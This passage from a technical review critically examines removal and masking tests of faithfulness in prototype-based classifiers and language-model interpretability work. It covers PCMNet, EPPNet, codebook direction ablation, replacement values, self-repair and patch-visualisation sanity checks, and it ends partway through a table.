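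An explanation can present the wrong prototype as the most influential, as ranking by similarity alone would have done for the restaurant review. Negative weights make the most influential prototype harder to identify, because a class can win when prototypes lower its competitors' scores. Then the reason for the answer isn't among the prototypes that support the winning class.

Because the ranking is mistaken, the "top" one per cent of prototypes in the group test may not be the one per cent that contributes most. This makes the test conservative, since ranking by contribution gives the highest possible comprehensiveness for a group of a given size.

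The explanation can also show the right prototype with the wrong text, because the displayed training text only approximates the prototype's vector. The group test can't detect this fault, since it removes only vectors.

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a two-part remedy, Faithful Alignment. To choose which prototypes to show, they rank them by their contribution to the predicted class and allow no negative weights in the last layer. To match prototypes to texts, they move each prototype after training to the exact position of its nearest training text, as in ProtoPNet's projection. In proto-lm, they enforce the rule against negative weights by deleting every link between a prototype and a class other than its own. ProtoTEx doesn't assign its prototypes to classes, so they replace its negative weights with zero during training.

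They then compared accuracy with and without the remedy on five tasks, using up to five language models. On average, accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, and fell by about three for ProtoTEx. Individual results varied widely. More than half of proto-lm's total gain came from one model, a BERT version that classifies cancer abstracts, whose accuracy rose from 84.3 to 94.0 per cent. On SST-5, the RoBERTa version of proto-lm lost 5.5 points. The worst losses were for ProtoTEx on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The BART version fell from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent and the BERT version from 66.7 to 53.0, close to guessing. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the reductions as minor overall, but that isn't a fair description of these two.

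The loss seems to depend a good deal on the language model. For ProtoTEx, it averaged about five points with BERT, RoBERTa and BART, but only about half a point with ELECTRA and Llama-2. Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx has this loss because its prototypes have no fixed class, so a prototype serving one class can end up on a training text from another.

The ban on negative weights may also be part of the explanation. As described, ProtoTEx feeds its last layer the distances to the prototypes, so a nearby prototype has a low value. Without negative weights, being close to a prototype can never raise a class's logit and can favour that class only by lowering the other logits more. Ranking prototypes by contribution would then tend to put distant ones at the top of the explanation, which ProtoTEx's designers surely didn't intend.

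The remedy fixes both faults by construction, and Koulogeorge and colleagues support it with an argument from the definition of faithfulness instead of a measurement. They think that comprehensiveness and sufficiency would become valid once a model has been aligned, but they didn't compare scores before and after alignment because they consider the "before" results meaningless. That comparison would have shown less than it seems to. When the explanation ranks prototypes by contribution and no contribution is negative, comprehensiveness is the sum of the listed contributions divided by the logit. A low score can't result from naming the wrong prototypes, since no other group of the same size would score higher.

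The share of the logit that the displayed prototypes supply would still be worth reporting with each explanation. If an explanation shows five prototypes out of a thousand and they supply 8 per cent of the logit, the user should know that it leaves out the other 92 per cent.

### PCMNet and the choice of ranking

Experiments on image models have measured how much the ranking matters. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, which learns to divide an image into a few parts, such as the lights and grille of a car. For every class, PCMNet groups the training examples of each part into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype, which the paper calls a concept. It has 2,954 prototypes for 200 bird species and 3,092 for 196 car models, or about 15 per class. It computes the logits by multiplying the prototypes' activations by the weights of a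 sparse linear layer.

Alehdaghi and colleagues measure faithfulness as F(*n*), the fall in output after removing the top *n* prototypes. They describe this as removing concepts from the model's reasoning, so it changes activations rather than pixels. They don't give a replacement value, though removing a term from a weighted sum most naturally means setting it to zero. One passage refers to faithfulness "under occlusion", but that seems to be a slip, because they hide parts of the image only in a separate robustness test.

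It is less clear which output F(*n*) measures. The paper defines it as a drop in confidence and later describes it as a drop in accuracy. It can't be a loss in percentage points of accuracy, because some values are larger than the model's original accuracy. PIP-Net, for example, has an accuracy of 88.5 per cent on cars and an F(5) of 95.66. The figures might be relative losses of accuracy or falls in confidence, so they are safer for comparing rows than for working out how many answers changed.

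Alehdaghi and colleagues ranked the prototypes in two ways, by activation and by contribution:

| Model | Ranked by | F(1), cars | F(5), cars | F(1), birds | F(5), birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | activation | 2.2 | 55.64 | 1.15 | 51.96 |
| ProtoPNet | contribution | 9.3 | 80.12 | 9.36 | 75.50 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | activation | 0.18 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 2.35 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | contribution | 9.43 | 93.15 | 9.40 | 89.77 |
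| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | activation | 0.02 | 60.62 | 0.01 | 54.14 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | contribution | 10.83 | 95.66 | 5.13 | 92.83 |
| PCMNet | activation | 37.94 | 63.3 | 41.82 | 75.24 |
| PCMNet | contribution | 59.33 | 91.73 | 55.13 | 89.88 |

Ranking by contribution gives a larger fall than ranking by activation in every comparison. The most striking case is PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 extractor on cars, where removing the five most active prototypes causes a fall of 1.21 and removing the five with the largest contributions causes a fall of 93.15. An explanation that listed the five most active prototypes would have shown the user almost nothing that affected the answer. These results measure, in image models, the first fault that Koulogeorge and colleagues found in text models.

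The rows for PIP-Net also show redundancy. F(1), for removing the largest contribution, is about 10 or less, but F(5), for removing the five largest, is 90 or more. The remaining prototypes can usually support the answer until nearly all of them are removed. Nauta and colleagues had reported that about four prototypes count towards PIP-Net's predicted class on the bird photographs, so removing the five largest contributions would often leave no evidence for that class, and F(5) should be near its maximum.

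PCMNet has by far the highest F(1), which Alehdaghi and colleagues take as a sign that its explanations are more faithful. But PIP-Net with ConvNeXt has a higher F(5) than PCMNet on both datasets when they rank prototypes by contribution, so which model is most faithful by their standard depends on *n*. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net compute their logits from the contributions alone, so a list of contributions describes the last layer equally accurately in both, whatever their values of F. The differences in F(1) mainly reflect how much of the evidence comes from one prototype.

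### More parts, smaller effects

Alehdaghi and colleagues' results for different numbers of parts support this reading. The first column gives the number of parts into which PCMNet divides an image. The paper also calls these parts prototypes, but the test must be removing cluster centres, since it can remove five prototypes even when there are only four parts.

| Number of parts | F(1), cars | F(1), birds | F(5), cars | F(5), birds | Accuracy, cars (%) | Accuracy, birds (%) |
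|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.96 | 71.42 | 91.01 | 85.64 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 70.11 | 66.7 | 91.33 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| 6 | 66.02 | 59.9 | 90.65 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| 7 | 62.47 | 55.7 | 91.25 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 59.33 | 53.0 | 91.73 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| 9 | 55.10 | 52.5 | 91.52 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 84.4 |

F(1) decreases steadily as the number of parts grows, while F(5) hardly changes. Alehdaghi and colleagues attribute the high F(1) of the smaller models to their reliance on fewer, more influential prototypes, which seems right. But if a larger fall meant a more faithful explanation, the four-part model would be the most faithful on cars by F(1) and almost the least faithful by F(5). These models differ in how many prototypes contribute to the score, not in how well the scoring sheet describes the computation.

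Designers can also set this concentration directly. The model in *Prototype Language Models* uses a fixed number of prototypes for each prediction. Limiting it to eight gave the most specific explanations, while higher limits spread each prediction over more prototypes. Removing the top prototype would presumably have a larger effect under the lower limit, simply because fewer others would contribute to the prediction.

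### Evidence that bypasses the prototypes

PCMNet's scoring sheet has a gap that the other two image models don't have. A second set of features, taken from the areas outside the parts, also feeds into the logits. Alehdaghi and colleagues call these features non-prototypical, and added them to catch details peculiar to a few classes, such as the webbed feet of an albatross. They tested versions of the model with only one kind of feature:

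| Features used | Accuracy, cars (%) | F(1) to F(5), cars | Accuracy, birds (%) | F(1) to F(5), birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 86.2 | 61.8 to 92.63 | 84.5 | 56.8 to 87.4 |
| Other features only | 79.4 | 42.80 to 75.73 | 78.15 | 35.9 to 67.7 |
| Both | 87.5 | 59.33 to 91.73 | 86.0 | 55.7 to 87.3 |

They report that the full model does best throughout. This is true of accuracy, but the prototype-only model has slightly higher F values on both datasets. One would expect this when a second source of evidence can partly make up for a removed prototype.

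The other features reach 79.4 per cent accuracy on cars without the prototypes. A prototype explanation therefore leaves out a lot of information, although this result doesn't show how much the full model uses it. Removing the top five prototypes doesn't show this either, because it leaves the rest in place. A more direct test would be to remove all the prototypes from the full model, then remove all the other features instead, and compare how much performance falls, as *Prototype Language Models* does with its two paths.

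In a separate masking test of PCMNet, Alehdaghi and colleagues covered a rectangle centred on the most active prototype's region, hiding 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the image. PCMNet's accuracy stayed stable at the lower levels and declined more gradually than that of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net. They attribute this to redundancy among PCMNet's prototypes. A small fall in accuracy therefore counts in PCMNet's favour in this test, even though a large fall counts in its favour when they remove the activation.

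The two results can both be true. Removing a prototype may reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer, and the network can find new matches elsewhere in the masked image. But covering the region around PCMNet's most active prototype often leaves its answer unchanged, so F(1) is not proof that the model needs the headlight in the picture.

### A faithfulness score without removal

Some researchers use "faithfulness" for a score computed without removing any prototypes. In *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, Atote and Sanchez (2024) modify ProtoPNet's training so that each image pulls several prototypes closer instead of only the nearest one. To compare the two models' explanations, they take the highest logit for each test image of a class and count it as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.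 The faithfulness score is the average of these values over the class.

The reasoning behind the score is that a high logit requires both high activations and high weights, and so indicates that the prototypes are relevant to the class. But the score does not distinguish one prototype from another, and researchers could compute it for a classifier with no prototypes. Suppose a model classifies 15 of 20 images correctly and the top logit is always 8. The score is (15 × 8 − 5 × 8) / 20 = 4. Doubling all the weights in the last layer would double the score to 8, although the model would give the same answers and every prototype would supply the same share of the evidence. If the top logits are about the same size, the score is accuracy on a different scale.

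Atote and Sanchez report scores for the ten bird species that were hardest for the models to classify. EPPNet scored higher than ProtoPNet on seven of the ten with a VGG-19 extractor and seven with ResNet-50. EPPNet is also more accurate overall with both extractors, so the species scores may add no information beyond the overall accuracy figures.

Atote and Sanchez ran a removal test, which they call pruning, by removing half of each class's prototypes at random. With ResNet-50, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 77.18 to 74.13 per cent and EPPNet's from 79.92 to 78.44. With VGG-19, EPPNet lost more than ProtoPNet, 0.61 points compared with 0.35. Atote and Sanchez conclude from EPPNet's small losses that its prototypes contribute substantially to the answers. This is the opposite of the usual inference, which Alehdaghi and colleagues also make. A small loss more naturally suggests that the model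 can classify almost as well with half of its prototypes as with all of them.

Even that conclusion would be premature, because removing prototypes this way is unlikely to change many answers. If the prototypes of a class contribute about equally, removing a random half from every class roughly halves all the logits, so the leading class stays ahead. Alehdaghi and colleagues also removed five prototypes from ProtoPNet on the same bird dataset, but they chose those that contributed most to the predicted class and left the prototypes of competing classes in place. They measured a fall of 75.50, whereas random removal lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by at most about three points in the results with VGG and ResNet extractors.

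## Comparing removal with random controls inside a language model

The models described so far have prototypes built into them, but researchers can also fit prototypes to an ordinary language model after its training. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with a codebook, a table of 400 vectors learned from the model's internal states. They call the vectors concepts, but they serve as prototypes. The method assigns each word's internal state to the nearest vector and shows users the other words assigned to that vector as the explanation.

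The language model never compares anything with the codebook and would give the same answers without it, so it has no corresponding activation or last-layer weight to set to zero. Garg and colleagues instead removed the vector's direction from the model's internal state.

### Removing a direction

They tested four language models (RoBERTa, BERT, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) on three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news into four topics. In RoBERTa and BERT, which have 12 layers, the codebook represents the states at layer 8, and a separate network learns to use it to reconstruct the states at layer 12. Each codebook vector is a running average of the states assigned to it, so it represents a group of words in context rather than one training example. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" in one negative review is assigned to a vector with 91 per cent of its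 words from negative reviews, while the same word in a positive review is assigned to a vector with 97 per cent from positive reviews.

For each sentence, Garg and colleagues used gradients to estimate which word contributed most to the model's answer, and took the codebook vector nearest to that word's state. They then removed the vector's direction from the sentence embedding, the single vector that represents the whole sentence. In RoBERTa and BERT this is the state of a special classification token, and in the other two models it is the average over all tokens. If **x** is the sentence embedding and **z** the codebook vector, the edited embedding is

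**x**′ = **x** − ( **x**·**z** / ‖**z**‖² ) **z**

The formula subtracts the part of **x** that lies along **z**, which is zero replacement for one direction. It also removes part of other prototypes that are similar to **z**. In RoBERTa's codebook for film reviews, the average cosine similarity between two vectors is 0.751. Removing one vector's direction from another with that similarity would reduce the second vector's squared length by 56 per cent.

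To measure the damage, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier with one hidden layer, to predict the label from unedited embeddings. They then tested it, without retraining, on embeddings of unseen sentences before and after the edit.

### What the two controls rule out

Garg and colleagues repeated the edit with a random direction, and again with a random codebook vector that the method had assigned to other words in the data. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent:

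| Model and task | No edit | Random direction | Random codebook vector | Selected codebook vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.77 | 81.90 | 61.97 | 5.94 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.21 | 91.21 | 88.86 | 61.27 |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.75 | 68.75 | 28.63 | 9.92 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.48 | 82.37 | 77.64 | 53.11 |
| BERT, toxicity | 89.95 | 89.95 | 86.06 | 73.72 |
| BERT, news | 74.58 | 74.33 | 73.65 | 64.92 |
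| Qwen, film reviews | 87.27 | 87.51 | 70.59 | 61.13 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83.12 | 83.63 | 65.22 | 58.09 |
| Qwen, news | 88.75 | 88.83 | 71.40 | 75.36 |

The random direction rules out the possibility that the probe fails after any edit of this form. It is a weak control for removal, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and the one it tests, and treats this as a strength of the control. That is reasonable when the experimenter adds a direction of fixed length, but projecting out a random direction removes very little. RoBERTa's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the edit removes on average 1/768 of an embedding's squared length.

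A random codebook vector lies where the model's states lie, so removing it usually takes away much more than removing a random direction does. This stricter control tests whether removing any learned direction would do as much damage as removing the selected one. Removing the selected vector did more damage in eight of the nine settings. The exception was Qwen on news, where removing a random codebook vector did more. Garg and colleagues don't report this control for LLaMA, where removing the selected vector lowered accuracy by 12.0 points on film reviews, 5.0 on toxicity and 1.4 on news.

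The stricter control also changes how much of the damage seems specific to the selected vector. For Qwen on film reviews, removing the selected vector lowered accuracy by 26.1 points, removing a random codebook vector lowered it by 16.7, and removing a random direction didn't lower it. The whole drop therefore seems specific when compared with the random direction, but only 9.4 points of it do when compared with the random codebook vector.

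Much of this nonspecific damage probably comes from something the codebook vectors have in common. Removing a random vector caused a drop of 17 to 44 points in the five settings where the vectors' average similarity is 0.68 or more, but only 1 to 5 points in the four settings where it is 0.60 or less.

Later studies offer ways to separate the two kinds of damage. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes learned features from a language model and, as a control, removes enough random features that the removed vector is about as long as the one under test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds directions to change a model's behaviour and compares them with three controls: directions of the same length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The tested directions had a mean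 effect of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. *SteerCheck* (2026) builds a control similar to the shuffled one by randomly reversing the differences between paired examples before averaging them. For the codebook, the equivalent would be an average of randomly grouped word states, which would keep what all the vectors share but lose what distinguishes them.

### Why accuracy fell below chance

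Removing the selected vector left the probe with 5.94 per cent accuracy on film reviews, a task with two classes. Deleting the evidence alone should have lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent. Reversing every answer after the edit would give 94.06 per cent, which is better than the probe did on the unedited embeddings. The edited embeddings therefore still separate the two classes, but the probe assigns most reviews to the wrong one.

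An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is the same for all reviews, and the second is positive for positive reviews and negative for negative ones. A positive review is at (5, 1) and its codebook vector is (3, 1). The part to subtract is 16/10 times the vector, or (4.8, 1.6), which leaves (0.2, −0.6). The second coordinate has changed sign, so the probe now classifies the review as negative. Similarly, a negative review at (5, −1) with the vector (3, −1) becomes (0.2, 0.6) and is classified as positive.

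Removing the negative vector from the positive review instead gives (0.8, 2.4), which strengthens the original answer. Random draws that include vectors of the opposing class are therefore a weak control, as they would have been in Proto-Trex. Garg and colleagues made such draws more likely by favouring vectors far from the selected one. They averaged five draws per sentence, which reduces noise but not this bias.

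The edit can add information. Garg and colleagues took the codebook and the embedding from layer 4 of RoBERTa and found that removing the selected vector raised accuracy on film reviews from 53.74 to 70.69 per cent. They suggest that this removed noisy or redundant features. Alternatively, the probe may be able to read the predicted class from the edit, because they used the full model's prediction to help select the vector, which makes the direction of the edit depend on that class.

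### When the effect can't be read from a weight

Because the probe has a hidden layer, we can't calculate the effect of a removal from a single weight the way we can with ProtoPNet's linear last layer. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, the output is 0.7. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so the two effects add up to twice the original output. The effect of removing *a* also depends on *b*, so the weight attached to *a* isn't enough to calculate it.

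Garg and colleagues show that their probe, a classifier they trained that isn't part of the language model, can no longer read the label correctly from the edited embedding at layer 8. This doesn't show whether the model itself uses the removed direction, because they don't put the edited embedding back into RoBERTa and run layers 9 to 12. If they did, the states of the individual words would still carry the sentiment of the review, and later layers could copy it back into the sentence embedding. The 93 per cent drop therefore establishes counterfactual reliance for the probe, but removing the direction might not change the model's own answer at all.

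### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an internal value can harm a model. The model can lose information about the input, which they call deletion, or the replacement can give it false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Experimenters who want to know how much a component matters are interested in deletion. The flipped reviews in the codebook study look like spoofing.

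To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, averaged over the inputs. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. The deletion is complete because a constant carries no information about the individual input. Any extra damage from using zero or the mean instead must come from spoofing, since no replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than this constant.

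Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as a value resampled from another input. Replacement with zero made the median component look about nine times as important as the optimal constant did. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the components with a reference ranking, obtained by using values from the same sentence with other names in it, which disturbs little except the names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

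In the two-coordinate example, whether the answer flips depends on the replacement value. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, setting the part along (3, 1) to its average instead of zero moves the positive review from (5, 1) to (4.7, 0.9). The probe still reads it as positive because averaging keeps what all the reviews have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampled values delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Garg and colleagues could have used averages in the same way to measure how much of the fall came from the component that the codebook vectors share.

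Later work suggests that the replacement value matters more for some questions than for others. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the most important of 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small stayed the same whether the experimenters used zero, the mean or a value from another input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports removal results of 81, 74 and 75 per cent with zero, mean and resampled values. But when the experimenters kept only the selected components and replaced all the others, the model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zero, 5 per cent with the mean and 3 per cent with resampling. The higher figure for zero is misleading because, as in the three-prototype example, replacing components with zero also deleted the evidence against the prediction.

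Using the mean can hide differences between components, so it isn't always the better choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares two sets of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. One set came from a model trained to reason and the other from its base model. Replacing either set's outputs with their mean lowered the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished them. The experimenters used zero instead, so they claim only that the heads are necessary under complete removal. Researchers haven't agreed on one replacement value, so it is safest to report results for more than one.

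### Later layers that compensate

A removed component can also seem unimportant because later layers make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond.

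In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the logit than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late layers of another type, which normally lower the predicted word's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

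Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied a great deal from word to word, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Part of it had a mundane cause. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its final internal vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after removal,

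change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough indication. The ratio also depends on the replacement value, so some of the apparent repair is a side effect of the removal method. Among the words where one head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and 100 per cent with zero.

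More recent work points to another source of compensation, one that is present even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has written. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction also scales with the previous layer's output. If a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next subtracts 0.7, removing the first layer's output also removes the correction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. An experimenter would see 70 per cent compensation, although no component had taken over the missing work. This pattern can't explain every case of compensation, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

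Genuine backups do exist, and experimenters can find them by removing components in combination. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the task with Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the model's heads by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking separates the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experimenters then removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much the effect of removing each one had grown, and the score rose to 0.94. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that most earlier studies also located compensating components only after a deletion.

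A prototype model with a linear last layer has redundant prototypes but no compensation of this kind, because removing one activation doesn't change the other contributions. A codebook vector at layer 8 feeds into four more layers, so the experimenter would have to run the model again for every group.

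## Masking the image regions that a prototype matches

Researchers can mask the image patch that a prototype matched and run the whole network again. This removes the match cleanly only if the activation came from that patch alone. In most image networks, pixels far outside the highlighted rectangle may also have contributed to the activation, and in vision transformers the attention layers let every patch use information from all the others.

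Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, designed a model that largely avoids this problem. Their Proto-BagNet classifies retinal scans as healthy or as showing drusen, fatty deposits under the retina typical of age-related macular degeneration.

### Why a small receptive field helps

The receptive field of a cell is the area of the image that can affect its vector. With ResNet-50, a common extractor for ProtoPNet, the receptive field is 427 by 427 pixels, or 74 per cent of a 496 by 496 scan. Proto-BagNet uses an extractor called BagNet, whose receptive field is 33 by 33 pixels, or 0.44 per cent of the scan. If an experimenter covers that square, the cell's vector keeps no information about what was there. With ResNet-50, covering the same square would leave uncovered nearly all the pixels that can affect the vector, and the cell might still match the prototype.

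Proto-BagNet has five prototypes for healthy tissue and five for drusen, and each contributes only to its own class. ProtoPNet uses the similarity of the single best-matching cell as a prototype's activation, but Proto-BagNet averages the similarities of the five best-matching cells (*k* = 5) because evidence of disease may appear in several places.

These changes reduced accuracy somewhat. On a test set of 498 scans, 250 healthy and 248 with drusen, Proto-BagNet classified 96.8 per cent correctly (about 16 errors) and a ProtoPNet 99.8 per cent (about one error).

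### Masking in two steps

Djoumessi and colleagues first masked everything in each scan except the five regions that best matched each prototype. With ten prototypes, this left at most 50 small squares visible, which cover 22 per cent of the scan if none overlap. The model's output hardly changed. The average predicted probability of drusen stayed at 0.03 for healthy scans and 0.96 for scans with drusen. The chance that a random drusen scan scores higher than a random healthy one was 0.992 with and without the mask.

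They conclude that the model bases its decisions only on the regions it highlights. This is true, but it follows from the design. Each similarity depends on one small square, and the mask leaves the squares with the highest similarities intact, so no prototype's activation can fall. An activation could rise only if a masked or partly masked square matched a prototype better than the original five did. The experiment therefore mainly checks that the mask doesn't create false matches. The same experiment would be much more informative on a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, where the masked pixels could have contributed to every activation.

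Djoumessi and colleagues then also covered the five regions of these masked scans that matched a given prototype. Covering regions that matched healthy prototypes raised the predicted probability of drusen on healthy scans by 0.27 ± 0.14. Covering regions that matched drusen prototypes lowered it on drusen scans by 0.42 ± 0.17. Given the averages above, the probability rises from 0.03 to about 0.30 on healthy scans and falls from 0.96 to about 0.54 on drusen scans. Both averages stay on the same side of 0.5, but the drusen average is so close to it that some individual predictions probably flipped. Djoumessi and colleagues don't report how many.

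Because these scans were already masked, a prototype can find its next-best match only in the few regions still visible. But several drusen prototypes may match the same deposit, and covering it removes evidence from all of them at once. The 0.42 therefore measures how much the answer depended on the matched regions, and may overstate how much it depended on any one prototype.

The test also lacks a comparison with covering other regions. Covering the regions of drusen scans that match healthy prototypes would be more useful than covering squares that no prototype matched, because it should raise the probability of drusen. Covering unmatched squares would be a poor control, since the design almost guarantees that it would have no effect.

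The test bears on content reliance because Djoumessi and colleagues also checked what the regions contained. An ophthalmologist marked the drusen on 40 test scans, and on average 84 per cent of the five regions that best matched a drusen prototype contained drusen the ophthalmologist had marked. All five drusen prototypes came from parts of training scans that showed drusen. The regions whose removal lowered the drusen probability were therefore mostly places where a doctor would also have seen the disease.

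### When the highlighted patch doesn't drive the activation

With an ordinary extractor, a tester has to find which part of the image produced the activation before masking it. ProtoPNet's display is based on the assumption that each cell reflects the pixels at the corresponding position in the image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

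For each image and prototype, they found the best-matching cell, ranked the image's pixels by their supposed importance to that cell, and blackened the highest-ranked *p* per cent. They then ran the network again and computed

τ(*p*) = (similarity at the same cell after blackening) / (original similarity)

A ratio near 0 means that the activation depended heavily on the blackened pixels, and a ratio near 1 means that it depended little on them. Plotting τ against *p* gives a deletion curve. The similarity is always measured at the original cell, so a good match elsewhere can't affect the ratio.

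Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the models' own displays with two other ways of ranking pixels. Prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, traces the similarity back through the extractor's layers and divides it among the pixels. SmoothGrads averages the similarity's gradients over noisy copies of the image. They also included a random ranking. The table gives the average of τ over values of *p* from 0 to 2 per cent, for patches in test images:

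| Model, extractor and data | Own display | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In every row, the models' own displays did better only than the random ranking, and ProtoTree's display on birds barely did that. In one example from a longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), blackening the pixels that the display highlighted had almost no effect, while blackening the top 0.5 per cent of pixels according to PRP cut the similarity to about 2 per cent of its original value. An experimenter who covered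 the displayed patch and saw no change would naturally have concluded that the model ignored the prototype, when in fact the mask was in the wrong place.

A display that marks the wrong region can also make a model look biased. ProtoTree's own display placed 51.9 per cent of the matched patches in test photographs of birds almost entirely on the background, while PRP placed only 0.5 per cent there.

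Comparing the ranking methods within a row is safer than comparing the two models, because the models convert distance into similarity differently. This matters most when Xu-Darme and colleagues apply the test to the prototypes' own training images, where the match is exact and ProtoPNet's logarithm is very sensitive to small changes. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of only 0.01 halves the score to 4.6. The same change would lower ProtoTree's similarity, which is e raised to the power −*d*², only from 1 to 0.99. Blacking out randomly chosen pixels reduced ProtoPNet's similarities on these images to between 0.60 and 0.77 of their original values on average, but left ProtoTree's at 0.99.

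Xu-Darme and colleagues also use the curves to estimate how much of the image a prototype responds to. They blackened pixels in the training images in the order PRP ranked them. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after they had blackened less than 2 per cent of the image, while for ProtoTree it took around 7 per cent. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes respond to larger areas. The similarity formulas may explain part of the difference, because the similarity falls to one fifth at a squared distance of about 0.19 in ProtoPNet and 1.6 in ProtoTree. The formulas can't explain all of it, because ProtoPNet with VGG-19 also needed about 7 per cent.

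### The receptive-field argument

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object to such displays on more basic grounds. They calculated that in most of the extractors used by earlier prototype models, the average cell's receptive field covers the whole image. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70 per cent of the image. They argue that highlighting 5 per cent of the image as the part that matched is misleading if every pixel can affect the cell. They add that a cell's position in the grid need not correspond to a position in the photograph. A network could swap the grid's rows and columns internally, and the display would then highlight the wrong place.

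The receptive field is only an upper limit on the region that affects a cell, though, and some pixels in it may have little effect. The deletion curves suggest that a small share of the pixels often matters a great deal. But they don't show that those pixels are sufficient for a match, because blackening 2 per cent of an image can destroy a match that also needed much of the other 98 per cent. To test whether a region is sufficient, the experimenter has to keep it and remove the rest.

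Carmichael and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They started from an image of random noise, restored the original pixels in order of supposed importance, and recorded how many it took for the similarity to return to its original value. Their own model, PixPNet, takes its features from an earlier layer of the extractor, where receptive fields are often smaller, and ranks pixels according to the exact receptive fields. In the table, the original display is ProtoPNet's method applied to the same networks:

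| Extractor, cut at an earlier layer | Average receptive field (% of image) | Pixels needed, original display (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
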